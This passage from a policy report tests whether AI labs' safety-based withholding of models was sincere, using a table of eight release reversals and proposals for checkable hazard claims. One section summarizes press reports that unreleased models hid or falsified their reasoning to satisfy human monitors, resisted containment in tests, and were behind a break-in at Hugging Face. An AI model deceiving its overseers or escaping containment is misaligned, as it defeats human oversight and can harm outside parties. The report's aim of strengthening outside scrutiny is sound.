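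| Reversal | 1. Conditions stated first | 2. Conditions or market | 3. Evidence published | 4. Same reason | 5. Unsaleable material treated alike | 6. Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's weights | Partly: none in February, some by August | Both: less fear of amateurs, and rival copies | Yes | Partly: later also a "test case" | No: full training data still private | Small: no product to sell |
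| DALL-E 2, realistic faces | Unknown | Both: new filters and a free rival | No test results | No: bias, then deception | Unknown | Small: a few months |
| Imagen | No | Both: new safeguards and pressure from ChatGPT | Partly: no measurements of bias | Partly: less about bias | Unknown | Yes: rivals reached the public first |
| Voice Engine, custom voices | Yes | Partly conditions: consent checks, but no known no-go list | Safeguards described, no known test results | Yes | Unknown | Yes, but the amount is unknown |
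| o1's reasoning | No | Market | No | No: the emphasis kept moving | No: visible in open-weight models, hidden in paid ones | Unclear: less appeal, but less copying |
| Deep research in the API | Withdrawn within a day | Unknown | Nothing on persuasion | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI's open weights | Partly: a testing standard, but no pass mark | Mostly market: rivals' models reduced the added risk | Yes | Mostly: competition and misuse | No: GPT-3's weights stayed private | No: secrecy supported API sales |
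| Mythos to Fable 5 | Yes, but no pass mark | Both: new safeguards and GPT-5.5 | Yes, with gaps | Mostly: comparison with rivals came later | Unknown | Unclear: few servers to sell it widely |

Adding up the favourable answers would give a misleading score. The questions overlap, because a company that states conditions is more likely to publish evidence that it has met them. One internal memo could also outweigh a whole row of answers.

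### The contrasts that matter most

The first question separates the cases better than any other. A reader of Anthropic's April announcement could have predicted roughly what it would sell in June, but OpenAI's statements about GPT-2 did not allow such a prediction. In May 2019 OpenAI listed considerations that had guided its release of the second model, including how easily different users could produce coherent text, how soon others might replicate the work, and how much demand there was for good uses. It did not say what level of any of these would justify the next release, so almost any decision would have been consistent with the list.

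OpenAI's rules about faces in DALL-E 2 were harder still to predict, because the reason given for them kept changing. In May 2022 the company tied its limit on realistic faces to bias. A few weeks later, The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* attributed the limit to fear of fraud with fake pictures of celebrities and politicians. By late September, according to OpenAI, users were making more than 2 million images a day. The company could have learned a lot by then, so it is believable that the filters improved. But a company that had learned nothing could have given the same explanation, and OpenAI published no results that would show which was the case.

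OpenAI published a long report on GPT-2 but gave up very little by waiting to release it. It published much less about Voice Engine, its voice-cloning model, yet left most of a growing market to start-ups for more than a year. The GPT-2 report is better evidence of whether the danger was real, while the lost Voice Engine sales are better evidence of whether OpenAI believed it was. A developer could supply both kinds of evidence, but none of the eight cases clearly has both.

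The fifth question is the most awkward for OpenAI. The company kept GPT-2's training data and GPT-3's weights private long after the original safety reasons had weakened. It also hides the raw reasoning of models it sells, but not of models it gives away. Hiding the reasoning looks like a commercial choice, as OpenAI partly admitted. The old data and weights more likely stayed private because of neglect. Publishing them would take legal work and earn nothing, so nobody at the company has much reason to reopen the decision.

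If neglect is the explanation, companies probably reconsider a safety decision when there is money in doing so and otherwise leave it alone. For the other reversals, a release timed to suit the market then shows why the company reconsidered, but not whether its original reason was honest.

None of the eight public records resembles the census papers, in which officials made a decision and then looked for a reason. The closest to an internal document is Anthropic's leaked draft post about Mythos. Its warning about hackers supports the company somewhat, but less than private minutes would, because Anthropic wrote the draft for the public.

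### How far to trust the tests

Eight cases are too few to show how often companies use safety as a pretext. Suppose that someone could establish that eight independent, randomly chosen warnings were all sincere. The true share of pretexts could still be 31%, because a run of eight sincere warnings would then occur about one time in twenty:

$$(1 - 0.31)^8 \approx 0.05$$

The actual sample is worse than this imaginary one because its eight cases are neither random nor independent. This report includes them because they became famous, and six of them come from OpenAI.

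Most of the table also depends on what the developers chose to publish. The census case shows that an incomplete file can mislead even when every document in it is genuine. Developers can also learn to pass the tests. A developer could state only conditions it already expects to meet, repeat the same reason for a year and release the favourable results.

Hindsight distorts the answers in both directions. GPT-2 led to no known disaster and free image generators arrived within months, which makes the early caution look foolish or insincere, but the people who made those decisions did not know that then. A release also makes the developer's earlier plan look firmer than it was. In November 2019, for example, OpenAI called a plan it had made in May its "original" one. Going back to the explanation given at the time, as courts do, helps with both errors.

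No test of this kind can detect a belief that people hold sincerely because it suits them. Someone with such a belief would state conditions, keep to one explanation and perhaps even accept losses. Thompson thinks Anthropic is in this position. In Stratechery, he contrasts it with OpenAI, which he says was at war with itself in the years after ChatGPT. If he is right, OpenAI's quarrels have been useful to outsiders, because former employees such as Brundage have publicly disputed the company's account of its history. A company whose staff agree will produce fewer such witnesses, whether or not the staff are right. The only remedy is to have someone outside the company test the model instead of asking about motives.

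### What happens when people discount warnings

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reports that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in tests. Some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

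Developers usually announce hazard claims themselves, but neither company announced this one. A publicity stunt is also unlikely because the sources were anonymous, and those with direct knowledge of what a release would mean told Axios they feared executives would choose profit over safety. But because the sources are anonymous, readers can't judge what each person saw or how many colleagues disagree.

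The danger is also different, because OpenAI's early warnings and Anthropic's warning about Mythos were mainly about what people would do with a model, while these employees fear what the model itself might do. Withholding it from customers would remove only part of that danger. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI's representative replied that the company's new safety requirements could slow releases.

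Past reversals give readers some reason to doubt the November warning. Two companies had each withheld a model as too dangerous, then released it or a closely related model within months. Later reports said that both again had models too dangerous to release. In the cases people remember, companies usually released such models eventually. Even if every earlier warning was sincere, the public has learned that these warnings don't reliably predict what a company will be selling next year. Famous reversals exaggerate this pattern, but readers can only learn from the warnings they have heard about.

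The opposing view is that each claim needs its own evidence. Whether GPT-2 could flood the internet with fake news in 2019 has no bearing on whether a model in 2026 can deceive the people monitoring it. Thompson makes a related argument in Stratechery about the government's order against Fable 5. He thinks people miss the point when they argue that Mythos was too weak to justify the order, because if Mythos is not powerful enough, a later model will be.

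Some of the evidence about the unreleased models does not depend on trusting anyone's motives. Mills points out that a mathematician at Anthropic used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. The proof shows how capable these models are, and the break-in shows that containment has failed at least once, but neither shows that the problem has no solution.

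Past reversals therefore justify giving less weight to a bare announcement, but not to a test result. A reader who has stopped trusting a company should ask it for more evidence. Assuming the danger isn't real would repeat the mistake the justices warned against in *Reeves*, of treating disbelief in one explanation as proof of another.

Too much doubt can be expensive. In an invented example, a bank could spend $1 million on urgent repairs that would prevent a $10 million loss, so the repairs are worth making if the chance of the loss is above 10%. A new warning, read correctly, implies a 15% chance, but earlier reversals lead the bank to treat it as 8%, so it doesn't make the repairs. It saves $1 million but takes on an expected loss of $1.5 million. Its doubt therefore costs it $500,000 on average, and the developer whose earlier warnings caused that doubt pays none of it.

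### Making a hazard claim checkable

A checkable warning needs both a condition for release and a date for reconsidering, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each supplied only one. In February 2019 OpenAI set a date and kept to it, but named no condition. In April 2026 Anthropic named a condition but no date. A developer that withholds a model could name the test result that would permit a release, the people who will judge it, and a date on which it will report progress and explain its decision, even if nothing has changed and the model stays withheld.

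Some thresholds may be too sensitive to publish, because attackers could learn from them what to aim for. The developer could still publish a hash of the document containing them, as Anthropic did for the unrepaired flaws that Mythos had found. OpenAI could have done this in 2025 with the biology thresholds it would not disclose to METR. Once the document was safe to release, readers could have confirmed that the company had not moved the thresholds to suit the results.

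Outsiders also need to test the withheld model in confidence and read the internal documents behind the company's decision. A private company is unlikely to come any closer to the 12,000 pages in the census case. The evaluators would have to be free to publish their conclusions. In 2019 OpenAI could block its partners' papers on safety grounds, and in 2025 METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of its review. A developer can reasonably ask evaluators to remove details that would help an attacker, but it should have no say over their conclusions. To check the concerns that Axios reported, evaluators would need to see the containment test results and interview staff privately. The public could then rely on a named institution instead of two dozen unnamed sources.

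The last requirement is a published review after the event. The best example so far is the 2019 report on GPT-2 by Solaiman and colleagues. It divides potential misusers into three levels, from curious amateurs to state-backed groups, and describes what OpenAI's monitoring found about each and what the company could not observe. It also describes uses that a longer delay might have held back, such as tools that help people write software. But nine of its fifteen authors worked at OpenAI, and the company published the final version together with the full model, so the report could not cover what people did with it afterwards. An independent review a year later could have compared OpenAI's original list of feared misuses with what had happened.

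Developers should also commission such reviews for models they never release, covering how they used each model internally and whether the feared behaviour appeared. The public would then have some evidence about the warnings developers stood by, and could judge the next warning by more than the famous reversals.
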